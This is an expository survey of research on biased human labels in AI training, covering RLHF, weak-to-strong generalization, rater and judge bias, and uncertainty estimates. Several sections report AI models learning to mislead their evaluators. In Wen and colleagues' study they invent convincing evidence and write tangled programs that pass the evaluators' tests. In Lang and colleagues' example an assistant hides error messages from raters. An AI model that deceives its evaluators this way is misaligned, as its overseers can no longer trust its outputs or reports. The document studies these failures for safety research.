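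If optimisation favors answers that raters wrongly approve, raters should make more mistakes after the model is trained than before. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this by training small language models on two tasks with checkable answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

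For the story task, they tried one reward model trained on general chatbot preferences and another trained on human judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so there they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled how their evaluators worked. The results were as follows:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
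|---|---|---|---|
| Story, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models had become better at making wrong outputs look right, by inventing convincing evidence for their answers or by writing tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Laziness doesn't explain the evaluators' errors, since they used the full three minutes on the story task both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

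The bias of a label therefore depends on what the labeler is looking at, and training can change that. If we assume for simplicity that every wrong answer in the second row is equally convincing and that evaluators judge independently, a majority of 101 evaluators would approve a wrong answer about 3% of the time before training and more than 99.9% of the time after it. Adding evaluators would thus reduce these errors before training but increase them afterward.

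Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of ordinary training practice, but that claim has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the training examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only respond to how plausible an argument sounded.

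Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the setting in the first row, using full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so optimising a reward model based on general human preferences had greatly improved performance on the true objective. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it can't fully explain the original drop in accuracy, although the critique's summary suggests that it does.

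Wen and colleagues defended the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argued that shortened inputs are common in training software and that real evaluators don't have time to check a long text either. The second point is fair, but a busy evaluator can look up a passage, which the reward model could not do.

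The critique did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two settings. It also found that about a third of the programming prompts had been cut, which may have affected the programming results less severely. The measurements of the evaluators' errors remain valid, and they show that people can become much worse at judging a model's output after the model learns from a flawed reward. They provide little evidence of how often this happens when developers give both models the information they need. Even in the original study, models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

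### Students that outperform their labelers

A model does not always reproduce the errors in its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training a large language model on labels from a much smaller one. They used the small model as a stand-in for people, to study whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

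The experiment has three steps. Researchers first train the small model on correct labels and have it label new examples, which it does imperfectly. They then train the large model on those flawed labels alone. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual measure of success, the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

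share recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. If it only copied the small model, it would stay at 60% and recover none of the gap.

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when they added a training term that encouraged confidence in its own predictions. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right even on hard problems that the smaller model had got wrong.

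These results suggest that a model trained on biased labels need not inherit the bias. The learner in the worked example had only an answer's labels and a vague prior, whereas GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from its earlier training. Plausibly, the labels mostly showed GPT-4 which task to do, and it could then use what it had learned as long as further training did not force it to match the labels exactly.

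Theoretical work since then has tried to say when this happens. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarizes a common result as

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that vanishes in the ideal case. A student that fits the labels perfectly has no misfit, so the inequality guarantees no improvement. Contrary to the usual advice, a student may therefore be better because it can't match its training labels. However, the result often assumes that the student can represent the truth, and *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cautions that such abstract results usually don't guarantee that practical training methods will find the better solution.

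*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work for the misfit between student and teacher: the student can represent more than its teacher, its training penalizes complicated solutions more heavily or differently, or researchers stop the training before the student has learned all the teacher's errors. In the last case, training longer on the same labels would shrink the student's advantage.

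Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show exactly which errors get through in a simple case. Their student has a fixed set of features, and its prediction is the weighted sum of these features that best fits the supervisor's labels. The supervisor's error splits into a part that the student's features can express and a part that they can't. With unlimited examples, the mean squared errors are

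supervisor's error = expressible part + inexpressible part

student's error = expressible part + A

Here A is the error the student would make even with correct labels, because its features can't fully express the truth either. The student copies all of the first part of the supervisor's error and none of the second, so it outperforms the supervisor only if the second part is larger than A.

Suppose the company's graders have a mean squared error of 5, of which 4 comes from their liking for a confident tone and 1 from quirks that none of the model's features can express. If A is zero, the model's error is 4. If the proportions were reversed, the model's error would be 1, although the graders would be no more accurate. In Li and Cai's example, supervisors with an error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6, higher than their own, in the other. More labels from the same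 supervisors would not reduce any of these errors.

This result helps to explain why the biases in the earlier cases survived training. Past medical spending appears in the insurance claims, so a model can easily learn that some patients generate less of it. A language model can also easily detect whether an answer agrees with the user. A capable student is most likely to learn biases that follow such visible patterns. The small models in the weak-to-strong experiments had learned from correct labels, and many of their errors probably came from lack of ability. Such errors may be more scattered than a rater's steady preference for agreement, and so easier for a student to ignore.

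The results were much worse in the experiments with reward models, which are closest to the company's situation. Burns and colleagues found that weak-to-strong learning was particularly poor for ChatGPT's reward models and that none of their methods worked consistently in every setting. Even full recovery would only have matched a reward model trained on human preferences, which are themselves a proxy. *Trust Functions* (2026) still describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on correct ones, and warns that confidently wrong labels can destabilize a student's learning on unfamiliar data.

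*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that existing studies generally assume clean task data, whereas real supervisors and their data often share systematic biases. It proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This could remove scattered mistakes, but a student that has learned a bias may be just as confident about the examples the bias affects. The extra loss term that Burns and colleagues used can make a student more accurate, but it also rewards confidence directly, so the student's confidence afterward is poor evidence that it is right.

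Researchers know that these students outperformed their supervisors only because they had kept the correct labels for comparison. Without those labels, they could not tell whether a student had improved on its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that would leave every supervisor's labels and every student's predictions unchanged. Under one, the first supervisor has a mean squared error of 11.25 and its student has an error of 8.25. Under the other, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is less accurate than its supervisor. No number of further labels from those supervisors would reveal which truth is correct.

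## Can the labels alone reveal their own bias?

Li and Cai's two possible truths, which produce exactly the same labels, illustrate a general problem. In a simpler case, raters compare two answers, A and B, and choose A 70% of the time. In the accurate world, A is better and the raters usually notice. In the biased world, B is better, but the raters usually choose A because they share a bias, perhaps toward a confident tone. A company that sees only the choices cannot tell from them which world it is in, because both worlds produce the same 70% rate.

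Collecting more choices can't help distinguish the two worlds. If k of n independent comparisons favor A, the probability of that sequence is 0.7ᵏ × 0.3ⁿ⁻ᵏ in both worlds. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between the worlds by the ratio of these probabilities, which is always 1. Someone who gives the biased world a 10% chance at the start should still give it 10% after a million comparisons.

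A learner that never considers the biased world becomes more and more certain, like the learner in the earlier table. If it assumes that raters choose the better answer 70% of the time, each choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by 7/3, and each choice of B divides them by 7/3. If it starts from even odds and sees raters choose A in 70 of 100 comparisons, its odds that A is better reach (7/3)⁴⁰, or about 500 trillion to 1, in either world.

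In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for quality control, where a company asks more people or models to review a label before accepting it. If the reviewers share a lasting bias, a method that treats their judgments as independent can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label. In their example, an annotator prefers the longer of two answers, and reviewers who also prefer longer answers approve the choice. They use the term "aliasing" for a check whose possible results are equally probable whether the label is right or merely popular with biased reviewers.

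Allowing for bias makes the learner more cautious, but how much doubt remains depends on its prior. Suppose the learner considers A and B equally likely to be better and assigns a 10% probability to the raters being biased. Biased raters choose A 70% of the time whichever answer is better, while unbiased raters choose the better answer 70% of the time. If the raters choose A about 70% of the time, the learner can eventually rule out the case where B is better and the raters are unbiased. The probability that B is better then settles at about 9%, and more labels don't lower it further. If the learner had started with a 50% probability of bias, it would have settled at 33%.

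Labels can expose a bias that makes raters contradict themselves. Suppose raters choose the first answer 60% of the time, whichever order the two answers appear in. The order doesn't change which answer is better, so they are right 60% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, an average of 50%. A bias toward confident answers causes no such contradiction, because a confident answer sounds confident in either position. A link between length and high scores is also only weak evidence of bias, since longer answers may really be better. Padding an answer with empty sentences would help distinguish bias from quality, but only because the tester already knows that the padding adds nothing.

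Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate how many comparisons it takes to tell two such worlds apart. On a set of hard cases, raters favor the better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. But the worlds also appear to differ in which action is better, as they do in the paper's proposed simulation. With ε = 0.2, raters would then choose the same action 70% of the time in both worlds. The paper calculates its query counts as if the label distributions differed, so those counts are unreliable. Its proposed solution, identifying the hard cases and taking a majority vote on them, has the same flaw because the majority would favor the same action in both worlds.

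### Why a panel of judges has the same problem

A company might hope to learn more from several judges who give numerical scores, since it could study how their scores differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this does not reveal an error the judges share. They split each judge's error into two parts, so that judge j gives answer a the score

score = v(a) + oⱼ + dⱼ(a)

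Here v is again the true value, and oⱼ is the judge's general leniency on this prompt. The last term, dⱼ(a), is the part of the judge's error that varies from answer to answer. It averages zero over the candidate answers, because oⱼ includes any average error.

Now take any function h(a) that also averages zero over the candidates. Add it to the true value of each answer and subtract it from every judge's error:

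(v + h) + oⱼ + (dⱼ − h) = v + oⱼ + dⱼ

Every score stays the same. The new errors still average zero, because dⱼ and h both do. h cancels in the difference between any two judges' errors, so their disagreement does not change. But the judges' average error has changed by −h. Any statistic a company computes from the scores alone has the same value before and after the change, which completes the proof.

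We can apply this to the confident wrong answer and the hesitant right one from the grading example. Suppose two judges give them an average of 7 and 5, and the second judge is two points more lenient throughout:

| | Confident answer | Hesitant answer |
|---|---|---|
| First judge's score | 6 | 4 |
| Second judge's score | 8 | 6 |
| True value if the judges have the order wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Shared error in that case | +4 | −4 |
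| True value if the judges have the order right | 8 | 2 |
| Shared error in that case | −2 | +2 |

The function h is +6 for the confident answer and −6 for the hesitant one. The judges may have ranked the answers correctly and only understated the gap between them, or they may have the order wrong, which would lead the company to choose the worse answer. Adding a thousand judges with the same error would not show which explanation is right.

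Requiring h to average zero excludes errors that raise or lower all answers to a prompt equally. The scores can't reveal those errors either, but such errors don't affect which answer wins. The proof also doesn't imply that every h is equally plausible. If true values must lie between 0 and 10, many choices of h are impossible, and someone who knows that an answer contains a false date can exclude many more. But this knowledge doesn't come from the scores. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding the shared error requires either an external anchor or further assumptions about how the scores arise.

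### Separating what people want from their mistakes

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of learning a person's goals (the true objective) from their actions (the data). People often act against their own goals, so the learner has to work out which actions reflect a goal and which are mistakes.

In another post from the Alignment Forum's value-learning sequence, Christiano isolated this difficulty by removing every practical obstacle. In his "easy goal inference problem", the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must produce a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open, because a perfectly accurate model of the person would only let a machine imitate the person. To do better, the machine needs a model of the person's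 errors to determine which parts of the behavior to discard, and he called this error model "the main affair".

Asking people what they want adds no information, because the table already contains their answers to every possible question. Trusting a person's considered answers more than their hasty choices seems sensible, but nothing in the table shows that this is right. Christiano grants that simple assumptions about error work well enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

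Steinhardt and Evans, in a sequel to Steinhardt's post on latent variables, show that a learner can infer the wrong preferences when its assumptions about error are wrong. A person who walks to a café that has already closed may appear to want a walk if the learner assumes the person knew the opening hours. In their worked example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late, so a perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice puts it off until the last day.

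The learner in the example assumes that Alice is rational apart from random noise. After watching her wait for six days, it is very confident that the paper is worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally writes it, the estimate returns almost to where it began, because the learner now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A second learner allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to immediate costs, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the paper. Alice's last action exposed a fault in the simpler model, which had predicted that she would keep waiting, but it didn't show what the fault was. If the data had ended on the sixth day, there would have been no sign of a fault at all.

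Accurate predictions are only weak evidence that a model has the right explanation, even when the competing explanations predict different actions in some cases. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on the hundredth. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model that accounts for the goal could predict all of them, but small errors elsewhere could easily make it less accurate overall.

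In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalize the problem by describing a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function that represents what the person wants, and p is a "planner" that turns any reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. A pair fits the observed behavior π when p(R) = π.

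Any reward function fits any behavior. To see this, choose a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π. This planner is absurd, and the usual remedy for absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and they find that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

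- The person wants nothing and behaves as observed anyway.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person always chooses the worst option and wants to avoid exactly what they do.

Given any pair that fits, a short program can apply the planner to the reward function and obtain π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Given π, a short program can also construct each of the three absurd pairs, so they are hardly more complex than π. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot exclude them.

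It also cannot distinguish a person's values from their opposites. If we reverse the reward function in the correct pair and use a planner that reverses it back before acting, the behavior is the same and the description is only two minus signs longer. In the company's case, graders who value accuracy but are biased toward confidence would fit the grades exactly as well as graders who have the opposite values and make the opposite mistakes.

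These results depend on the programming language, because one could design a language that gives the correct pair the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also suspect that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument about reversed values does not depend on this conjecture.

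People infer one another's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They argue that a machine needs these "normative assumptions" too, because no amount of observed behavior can supply them.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Rational raters can still share an error. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who judge sensibly but see only part of an AI assistant's work. In one example, the assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Raters see only a log, and the assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of it.

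Suppose the driver is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, a failed one subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. A visible failure then has a total value of −4 and a hidden one −5. But a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver, which has a value of 1. If raters who see this log suspect a hidden failure with probability q, their expected value is

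q × (−5) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 6q

This is higher than −4 unless q exceeds 5/6, so raters prefer the honest log only when they are more than 83% sure of a hidden failure. Below that level, the assistant learns to hide its errors under standard training.

Lang and colleagues show that a developer who knows exactly what raters see and believe could correct for this in some tasks but not in others. They prove that unlimited comparisons determine the value of each course of events up to a constant and what they call the "ambiguity", which is the set of all changes to the rewards that leave the raters' expected value unchanged for every possible log.

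In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant turned off error messages. Raters' choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two cases. If raters consider the cases equally likely, a true value of 11 for both leads to the same choices as 111 with error messages off and −89 with them on. A developer who inferred the second pair of values would train the assistant to turn error messages off. In a simulation with a 50% chance of successful installation and q = 0.5, a learner with a correct model of the raters still trained the assistant to hide its errors.

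In a similar example, the labels leave no ambiguity about the value of each behavior. The assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a numerical library. A successful NumPy installation normally adds nothing to the log, so raters can't tell it from stopping after Python. But the value of stopping early is a sum of rewards for individual steps, and comparisons between other, unambiguous logs determine that sum. The value of successfully installing NumPy then follows from the raters' average over the two possibilities. In simulations with trusting and with suspicious raters, a learner that modeled their beliefs found the best behavior in both cases, while standard training failed in both.

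Lang and colleagues also show that, when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. These results assume that raters choose according to the usual σ formula, applied to the value they expect, so that missing information is the only source of bias. Raters who favor a confident tone would violate this assumption even if they could see everything.

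### What a better model of the rater can guarantee

If we have to make assumptions about raters, we need to know how accurate those assumptions must be. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that a model of a person can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a badly wrong reward function. Their proof changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions in the dataset, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

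For the encouraging result, they assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, both for the person and for the model. This means that the curve bends downward everywhere by at least some amount c. They then show that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behavior and the behavior that the model predicts from the true reward. As the model approaches the truth, the bound shrinks to zero. Simulated biases and data from people playing the video game Lunar Lander fit this optimistic picture. Strictly speaking, however, only the upper limit on the error has to fall as the model improves, and the error itself could rise along the way.

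In the biased world, the theorem does not rule out a complete reversal of the true preference. The usual model predicts from the true values that raters will choose A 30% of the time, but they choose it 70% of the time, so D is 0.34. Under the σ formula, the model infers a score difference of 0.85 in favor of A when the true difference is 0.85 in favor of B. The squared error is 2.9, which is within the theorem's upper limit of at least 3.2. The company also can't measure D from its labels, because that requires the true reward, and the fitted model predicts the raters' choices perfectly in both worlds. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the reward if the model were right, and do not examine whether this holds.

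Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take another approach and work out exactly which wrong assumptions do no harm, given unlimited data. A common model assumes that people are more likely to take an action the more valuable it is, according to a specific formula. The formula can be wrong about almost every probability and still lead to the right optimal behavior. The condition is that in every situation, the best action is the one the person takes most often. (The paper also assumes that the person takes every action at least occasionally, but suggests that most algorithms could do without this.)

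Under this condition, raters choose the better answer more often than the worse one, so random flips leave rankings intact. In the biased world the condition is not met, and the guarantee fails. The company was therefore trying to find out whether this condition holds.

The formula must be much more accurate if the learner has to correctly rank all possible ways of behaving, not just find the best one. It can then be wrong only about how noisy people are. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error. Skalse and Abate also find that no standard model can guarantee the right optimal behavior if it is wrong about how people weigh the future against the present, as the simpler model of Alice was. These results count any difference in optimal behavior, however small, as a failure, so they don't show that a slightly wrong assumption does much damage.

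### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A well-known method can estimate the accuracy of judges without any correct labels if there are at least three judges whose errors are independent given the true label. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) develops a general version, which estimates a model's error from three separate parts of its input. The idea is easiest to see with three judges who give yes-or-no verdicts, each as accurate on true cases as on false ones.

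Let judges i and j be right with probabilities aᵢ and aⱼ. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ), which we can rearrange as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

Two judges give only one equation for two unknowns. Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns. If every pair agrees 68% of the time, each product is 0.36, and the factors are either all 0.6 or all −0.6. So either each judge is right 80% of the time or each is right 20% of the time.

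The two solutions are again the accurate and biased worlds. Steinhardt and Liang acknowledge that unlabeled data can't be used to tell them apart, just as swapping the meanings of the digits 0 and 1 would leave such data unchanged. Their method reports the lower of the possible error rates, which is correct as long as the model's predictions match the true labels better than any rearrangement of those labels. This is a modest assumption for judges who are right more often than wrong overall.

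Independence is much harder to justify. Suppose a fifth of all answers are so misleading that all three judges reach the same wrong verdict. On the rest, each judge is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Half of the answers in each group are correct. The judges' true accuracy is 72%, but each pair agrees 86% of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 92%. The shared errors raise the estimate because they increase agreement, which the method uses as evidence of accuracy.

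The mistake can't be detected from the verdicts alone. If the misleading answers had instead been easy ones that all three judges got right, each combination of verdicts would have occurred just as often, but the true accuracy would have been 92%. With three judges, the assumption of independence even fits the verdicts perfectly. Adding a fourth judge could in principle show that the verdicts are unanimous too often for the judges to be independent, but not whether misleading answers or easy ones are the cause.

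Steinhardt and Liang offer an extension for labels with several subclasses, such as different ways of writing the digit 4. The errors then need to be independent only within each subclass. "Wrong answers that sound right" could be one subclass, if the judges' responses distinguish it from the others. But the extension also assumes that somebody knows which label each subclass belongs to, and convincing wrong answers are difficult because people give them the wrong label.

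More recent methods model the shared bias. *CARE* (2026) combines the scores of several AI judges while allowing for hidden factors that affect them all, such as a preference for long or formal answers. Afrin and Shihab's proof shows that the scores alone can't determine which shared factor is quality and which is bias, so any such method must rely on assumptions to tell them apart. Afrin and Shihab also tested *CARE* with five judges on 120 school mathematics problems, using it to pick the best of 32 answers. Its pick was correct 9% of the time, compared with 10% for a plain average of the scores, a difference well within the margin of error. This is a weak test because the model that wrote the answers solved few of the problems.

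Yang and colleagues propose a system that jointly tracks the probability that a label is right and the probability that a shared bias is present. When another review would be uninformative, the system can request a fresh label or send the case to a final arbiter. Where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, joint tracking reduced the expected cost of errors and checks by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking the two probabilities separately. The guarantee that the system's decisions are optimal requires knowing how often reviewers approve right and wrong labels, with and without the bias. A company would have to estimate those rates from cases where it already knew the right label.

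## What do ensembles and other uncertainty estimates measure?

A company can also build a panel of judges by training several copies of its own grade model as an ensemble. According to *RewardUQ*, such ensembles are the most common way to estimate the uncertainty of reward models. The copies are likely to share even more errors than outside judges do, because they all learn from the same grades.

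### How an ensemble turns disagreement into uncertainty

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the usual method, which is to train several neural networks, five by default, on the same data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Each one predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² for the label. The researchers also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, but this made the results worse, perhaps because such a resample leaves out about 37% of the distinct examples.

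Random starting weights are enough to produce disagreement because many different networks can fit the same data about equally well. Networks that fit the data must make similar predictions where examples are plentiful, but they can differ where examples are sparse, so a wide spread in their predictions suggests a lack of data. In the original experiments, ensembles were more uncertain about inputs unlike those in the training data.

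The ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of the networks' distributions. Its mean is the average of the μₘ, and its variance is

variance = average of (σₘ² + μₘ²) − (average of μₘ)²

which we can rearrange as

variance = average of σₘ² + variance of μₘ

This is the earlier decomposition of total variance, with trained networks representing the plausible parameter settings. The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty.

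Suppose five networks predict grades for two answers, and each network puts the variance of a single grade at 1:

| Answer | Predicted means | Average | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | 6.9, 7.0, 7.0, 7.0, 7.1 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| In a language the graders rarely saw | 3.0, 4.5, 5.0, 6.0, 6.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The ensemble is useful for the second answer, where the company should collect more grades or ask somebody who speaks the language. But for the first answer, the epistemic standard deviation is only 0.06, even though the prediction is 7 and the true value is 2.

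The training method makes this outcome likely. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend training with a "proper scoring rule", which gives the best expected score to a network whose predicted distribution matches the true distribution of the labels. When the labels come from graders, a network scores best by predicting how the graders grade. Five networks that all succeed at this will agree with one another and with the graders.

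### When every network misses the same pattern

Networks can also agree because they have all failed in the same way. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with a regression problem in which they know the right answer. The average label follows the curve

f(x) = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³))

for x between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of x². Below x = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full oscillations and there is very little noise. Above 0.4, it declines smoothly and the noise is much larger. A good method should therefore report high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty on the left, and the reverse on the right.

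On the left, the deep ensemble's networks had not learned the oscillations, and they all fit a similar, overly smooth curve. Because their predictions agreed, the epistemic estimate stayed low, while the aleatoric estimate rose far above the true noise.

The usual loss function explains the second result. For each example, a network with predicted mean f̂ and predicted variance σ̂² incurs a loss of

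(y − f̂)²/(2σ̂²) + ½ ln σ̂²

If f̂ is fixed, the average loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared distance between the labels and the prediction. That distance has two parts:

σ̂² = σ² + (f − f̂)²

Here σ² is the true noise variance. The network has no separate output for the error in its mean, so its noise estimate includes that error. For example, if it predicted a flat line through the middle of the oscillations, it would estimate a noise variance of about 0.5. The true noise variance at x = 0.1 is 0.0001.

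More data reduced the ensemble's bias but did not eliminate it. With 100 training examples, the average epistemic variance was 0.007 and the average bias was 0.147. With 500 examples, they were 0.004 and 0.100. Variance is in squared units, so its square root should be compared with the bias. The square roots are about 0.08 and 0.06, so the gap is smaller than between the raw figures, but the bias is still larger in both cases.

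Jiménez and colleagues tested eight methods. By the same comparison, the bias exceeded the epistemic estimate for six of them at 500 examples, though only slightly in one case. The other two, both approximate Bayesian methods, gave epistemic estimates several times larger than their bias. Their larger estimates aren't obviously better, because these methods also estimated the noise poorly.

Disagreement within a deep ensemble also doesn't show how much the predictions would have changed with a different sample, because all the members train on one dataset. To measure this, the researchers drew 20 new datasets and trained 10 networks on each. The variance across all 200 networks was 0.041 with 100 examples per dataset, about six times the ensemble's estimate. With 500 examples it was 0.013, about three times the estimate. They therefore advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

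All of these errors are departures from f, the average label. Label bias is an additional error in f itself. In the grading example, f is 7 for the confident wrong answer and the noise variance is 1. If the networks all predicted 6, the one-point error would raise the aleatoric estimate from 1 to 2, which might prompt an engineer to investigate. If they all predict 7, the aleatoric estimate is 1 and the epistemic estimate is close to 0, so the five-point label bias doesn't appear in either.

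The more thorough procedure with 200 networks would not help, because every new dataset would come from the same graders. The usual check on held-out data would not help either. Jiménez and colleagues sensibly recommend it for finding a model's own bias, and it would show an error if the networks predicted 6, but a prediction of 7 would match the held-out grades.

### What averaging removes and what disagreement measures

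We can work out how much of a panel's error its disagreement can reveal. The calculation is the same for separate AI judges and for the members of an ensemble. Leave aside general leniency, which does not affect how answers rank, and write judge j's error on an answer as

eⱼ = c + uⱼ

where c is the error that all the judges share and uⱼ is judge j's own. Suppose that all these errors average zero over the candidate answers and are independent of one another, and that every uⱼ has the same variance, Var(u). If there are J judges, the error of their average score is c plus the average of the uⱼ, so

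variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Averaging divides the judges' individual errors by J in this formula but leaves the shared error untouched.

Now take the difference between one judge's score and the panel's average. Both contain the true value v and the shared error c, so these cancel, and only uⱼ minus the average of the u's remains. The average squared difference, which Afrin and Shihab use as their measure of disagreement, has an expected value of

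expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The factor (J − 1)/J appears because each judge's own error is also part of the average. Var(c) does not appear at all.

In the following example, each judge has a total error variance of 4. What differs is how much of it the judges share:

| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 similar judges | 3 | 1 | 3.25 | 0.75 |
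| 100 similar judges | 3 | 1 | 3.01 | 0.99 |
| 4 independent judges | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The four independent judges disagree four times as much as the four similar ones, but their average is far more accurate, so a company that trusted the panel with less disagreement would choose the less accurate panel.

Adding similar judges mainly makes the company overconfident. If it assumed that the judges' errors were independent, it would estimate the variance of the average's error as Var(u)/J. Going from four similar judges to a hundred would then lower the estimated standard error from 0.5 to 0.1, while the true standard error would fall only from 1.8 to 1.7.

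It is often convenient to express this as an effective number of judges, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate. If ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors, which here equals Var(c)/(Var(c) + Var(u)), then

effective number = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The similar judges have a correlation of 0.75, so four of them are equivalent to 1.23 independent judges and a hundred are equivalent to 1.33. A panel of any size with correlation ρ is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent judges, which here also rounds to 1.33.

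For an ensemble trained on the company's grades, c includes any label bias the networks have learned and any patterns they have all missed. The formula does not separate the two.

### How independent are real judges?

The proof in the previous section showed that scores alone can't reveal Var(c), so measuring it requires a separate standard of correctness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used human answers as that standard. Nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct.

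The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Kohli then simulated how accurate a majority vote would have been if each model had made its usual mistakes independently of the others, and repeated the analysis on three more datasets:

| Task | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if independent |
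|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same question, other sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two answers is better? (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was never much better than its best member, and on three of the four tasks it was worse. That comparison is a little unfair to the panel, since identifying the best member requires the correct answers. The panel's shortfall against independent voting doesn't depend on knowing which member is best.

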